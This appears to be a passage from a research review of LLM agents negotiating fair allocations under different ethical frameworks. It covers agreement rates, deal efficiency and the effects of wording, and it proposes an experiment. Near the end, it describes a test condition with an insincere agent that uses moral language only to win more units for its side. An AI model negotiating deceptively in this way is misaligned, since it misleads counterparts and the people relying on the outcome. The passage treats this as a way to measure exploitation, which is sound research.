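Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from the debate, because the final joint allocation can satisfy criteria that neither agent would have met alone. But they score each agent's last proposal separately and don't report how often the two proposals matched. In the debate they describe in full, the agents agreed on beds, ventilators and surgery by the second round, then kept promising more medicine. The hospital had 45 units, but the final proposals allocated 50 and 53. The lowest need score in the utilitarian agent's allocation fell from 0.50 in its first proposal to 0.25 in its last. Chaki and colleagues present this case as a negative example and exclude impossible allocations from their statistical tests.

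The debates with a prejudiced opponent are more informative about exploitation. In one, the opponent first gave four patients nothing, then offered some of them small amounts of medicine and nursing after the egalitarian agent objected. Chaki and colleagues call this mitigation rather than conversion. But the prejudiced opponents also influenced the first agent, whose own allocation left the worst-off patient with less under all five frameworks in the results. The Rawlsian agent's score on its own measure fell from 0.668 to 0.593, while its opponent's was only 0.061. An unreasonable partner would have reason to exploit a negotiator that makes concessions in this way.

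The paper attributes the agents' failure to converge to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. But two negotiators only need one division that both will accept, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. A simpler explanation is that no allocation is best by every framework, which Chaki and colleagues prove for an imaginary cake shared by six people. One person enjoys each slice more than the last, so the utilitarian gives him the whole cake. Another only wants to be included, so the Rawlsian must give him some.

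The experiment used LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. Newer models might make fewer mistakes with the medicine, but the test would still assign a framework to only one side.

### Agents that agree too easily

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to settle moral dilemmas with a copy of itself. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed characters. Most of the pairs differ over practical matters, such as whether to cut costs or improve quality, or whether to follow procedure or improvise. The model and its copy have up to seven turns to find a solution. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether they have agreed and scores the solution from 0 to 5 by how well it serves "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Negotiations that end without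 agreement score 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of dialogue that led to high scores.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. A separate model compared the solutions and picked the trained model's over the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons it could decide, depending on how the models generated their text. A model trained towards collective agency without negotiation did worse than the original model at resolving conflicts, so practice in negotiating seems to have mattered. However, Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, and they warn that faster agreement may mean "premature compromise".

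In one of their examples, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent must protect confidentiality and the other must seek justice for the prisoner. They agree that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. This is sensible advice, but if the client refuses, the therapist faces the same dilemma. The towns could similarly agree to respect both need and contribution without settling how many units the store should release.

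Both copies also had instructions to promote collective agency and to take account of the other side's aims. They began with a common goal, whereas North's and South's agents do not have one.

Language models may lean towards agreement even without such instructions. *The Social Laboratory*, a 2025 study of 362 debates, found that agents built on a small Llama model ended with similar positions in the vast majority of cases, although nobody had asked them to reach a consensus. In a bargaining game described in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while agents that calculated their best strategy often refused. If 95% of such agents agreed when given a shared language, an experimenter would need to know how many agree without one to tell whether the language helped.

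Under a different procedure, unanimous agreement can be rare. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports debates between agents that represent people with different stakes in a decision. When the agents had to choose from a fixed list of actions, they all agreed in only 6% of debates. Letting them suggest new actions raised this to 9%. A moderator could combine their suggestions into a coherent plan in 82% of debates, but the agents didn't reach those plans by themselves. When the moderator showed them the plan, at least two thirds of the agents accepted it in every debate, but they were never unanimous because each wanted a different change. These results are discouraging for a shared language that only lists the options, and give more support to using a mediator that turns the agents' reasons into a proposal.

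### How good the deals are

Studies of commercial bargaining use newer models and measure results more precisely, since a price is easier to score than a moral compromise. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains. They took about three rounds on average, and only 66.2% of the gains remained after losses from delay. Ideally rational bargainers would have kept 96.4%.

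*From Chats to Markets* (2026) similarly finds that agents reach agreement easily but rarely reach a good one. A Claude model reached efficient deals, with no possible gains left unclaimed, in only 21.2% of its tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. The rate for deals that were both efficient and reasonably even was below 9% for each model. In the price negotiations of *TERMS-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 closed slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.7 (99.4% against 98.2%) but had a lower overall score (0.53 against 0.66). If these agents had negotiated for the towns, judging them only by how often they reached agreement would have rated them all as excellent.

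The agents often miss better deals because they don't ask what the other side needs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gave pairs of agents different projects that drew on the same resources. Both agents requested equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a poor outcome. Equal division sounds fair and requires less discussion, so North's and South's agents might settle on 45–45 without either considering what its framework implies. A definition of need could help by prompting the agents to exchange the relevant figures.

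But having the figures may not be enough. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their partners valued. These agents represented the preferences accurately in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better results, and the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to state, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return. This made individual moves look more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. This is the closest thing to direct evidence about imposing a structure on negotiation, and it suggests that how well agents' messages read is a poor measure of a shared language.

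### Defined principles and changed wording

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment on choosing a principle for distributing income, with groups of language models in place of the students. Every agent received the same definitions of justice. Of the 33 groups, 29 chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, and 3 failed to agree. Of the 34 human groups in the original experiment, 23 chose that principle and 7 failed to agree.

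Deck and colleagues then changed the language of the text that described each agent's character. The definitions of the principles were meant to be the same throughout, but the results were not:

| Language of the character description | Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum | Groups that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Mandarin | 27 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Spanish | 17 of 34 | 15 of 34 |

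The results also varied with the choice of model. Fourteen of 33 groups of Chinese models chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 groups of American models. Two towns that bought agents from different countries might therefore get agents that favour different principles of justice, even if both used the same definitions. None of the agents had an assigned ethical framework, so the experiment can't show whether the definitions would have helped agents that started out opposed.

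The form of a question can also change which standard of fairness a model applies. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) finds that language models almost always accept a division in which nobody would prefer another person's share, and almost never accept one that relaxes this standard. People distinguish between the two much less sharply. But asking a model whether its share is acceptable is a different problem from asking whether it would trade, so a deployed system's criterion of fairness depends on which question its designers ask.

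Discussion can change the agents' principles. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after deliberating in a group. If South's agent became more utilitarian during the talks, it might accept 60–30 because it had stopped applying the framework its owners chose. An experimenter who counted only agreements would record this as a success. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the rules of debate, as well as the arguments, substantially affected how three models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes.

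### Giving both sides the same knowledge

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, come closer to testing what shared information does. Two agents, one representing self-driving cars and the other human-driven cars, bargain over what share of the road each group gets. In each of up to five rounds, both agents announce the share they claim. They reach a deal as soon as their claims add up to no more than the whole road, and any unclaimed share goes unused. If they reach no deal, each group gets a share in proportion to its traffic.

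Some agents had orders to get as much road as possible, and others to reach a division that was fair to both groups. Half of the negotiations also gave both agents the same information about traffic and safety. With 45 mixtures of traffic and three repetitions of each, the experiment comprised 1,080 negotiations. When both sides had the traffic information, the results were:

| Agents told to be fair | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
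|---|---|
| Neither | 32% |
| Only the human drivers' agent | 55% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent | 84% |
| Both | 99% |

The fair pairs agreed almost every time, even though nobody told the agents what "fair" meant. Both agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 3 12B, so they probably understood the word in much the same way. Only 73% of their deals used enough of the road to meet the study's standard of efficiency, because both agents tended to claim too little.

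The traffic information did not always help. When only the human drivers' agent was trying to be fair, removing the information raised the agreement rate from 55% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent had used it to justify larger claims, for example by pointing out that human drivers react more slowly and need more space. North's agent might similarly go through a definition of need item by item and find reasons to ask for more. But when both agents were fair, the information raised the share of efficient outcomes from 56% to 73%, so shared knowledge can improve agreements even where it doesn't make them more common.

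Zhou and colleagues also conclude that it matters which agent is the fair one, since the agreement rate was 84% in one case and 55% in the other. But the selfish agents' instructions differed slightly. The agent for self-driving cars was told to get as much road as possible "even if this harms" human drivers, while its counterpart was told to do so even if this reduced the other side's share of the road. The first instruction sounds harsher, which may explain part of the gap.

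### A test that would answer the question

A decisive experiment would vary two things at once: whether the agents have shared definitions and whether they hold the same ethical framework. Suppose it produced these agreement rates:

| | No shared definitions | Shared definitions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same framework | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Different frameworks | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

Agents with the same framework have no ethical disagreement, so the 6 points measure how far definitions prevent ordinary misunderstandings. The other 14 points would be evidence that definitions also help with ethical disagreement. If the bottom row rose only from 50% to 56%, the definitions would only have made communication clearer. The task has to be hard enough that agents with the same framework sometimes fail to agree. Zhou's fair pairs agreed so often that a definition could hardly have raised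 their rate of agreement.

The agents without definitions should get the same meter readings and a text of similar length. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from one group having more to read. Both agents must accept the same numbers, and a program should reject any deal that exceeds the 90 units. The agents' instructions shouldn't tell them to agree. A third group could use the structured values that Edelman and colleagues propose, which would test whether agents need to share reasons as well as definitions.

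It also matters whether the two frameworks permit any of the same divisions. The sufficiency view and maximin both accept 60–30, so a shared language could help their agents find it. If South's residents refuse to give anything up, need and contribution have no division in common, and the agents can only compromise. The experiment should report the two kinds of case separately, because a language that helps agents find a division both frameworks accept may not help them when there is none.

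Before the negotiation starts, the experimenter has to check that each agent is applying the framework it was given. *OMIT the Action* (2026) suggests a test that assigns a model one of five ethical theories and presents the same dilemma in different frames. A model that applies its theory consistently should favour the same outcome each time. North's agent could likewise judge twenty divisions alone, each described in two ways, and repeat the test after the negotiation to see whether its principles had changed. The two agents should also run on models from different companies. Even then, they may have more in common than their owners do, because according to *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the moral grounds that leading models cite are more like one another's than like those people cite.

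The agreement rate is then the first of four measures, and the second is the value lost. If the agents settle on 40–40, they leave 10 units unused that could have made both towns better off by their own agents' standards. If they fail to agree, they lose everything. The experimenter can calculate this loss separately for each framework, to avoid comparing scores between frameworks, and should count delay as part of it.

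The third measure is stability. The experimenter repeats each negotiation with the towns' names exchanged, the instructions translated, or the other agent speaking first, and records how much the division changes. A shift from 60–30 to 50–40 after a change of language would mean that the allocation of 10 units depended on the translation. Shared definitions ought to reduce such shifts, and this may be their most likely benefit.

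To measure exploitation, the experimenter replaces South's sincere agent with one that only tries to get more units for South and can use any moral terms it likes. Suppose a sincere agent averages 45 units with or without shared definitions. If the insincere agent averages 49 without them and 52 with them, the shared language has raised the gain from lying from 4 units to 7. Definitions could also reduce that gain, because North's agent can check South's claims against them.

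An experiment of this kind would need about 300 negotiations per group to reliably detect a rise in agreement from 70% to 80%, and about twice as many per group to detect a 10-point difference between two such rises. That is affordable with small models, but the result would matter most for the models people are likely to use as negotiators.

### How close the existing studies come

| Study | Shared definitions | Different frameworks | What it measures |
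|---|---|---|---|
| Chaki and colleagues | No | One agent only | Quality of each agent's proposal |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | A common goal, not definitions | Opposed priorities, mostly practical | Agreement, speed, quality as judged by a model |
| Deck and colleagues | Yes, for every agent | No | Agreement, effect of language and model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Traffic knowledge, given or withheld | Selfish against fair | Agreement, unused road |

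None of these studies gives agents opposing theories of justice and compares those that share definitions with those that don't. Zhou and colleagues have the nearest design, since they vary shared information and the agents' aims together and measure waste as well as agreement. A researcher could adapt it by replacing the traffic information with definitions of need and contribution. One agent would then divide by need and the other by contribution, instead of being selfish or fair. The fallback, which divides the road in proportion to traffic, would also have to change. It resembles dividing by need, so an agent that believed in need would have little reason to make a deal.
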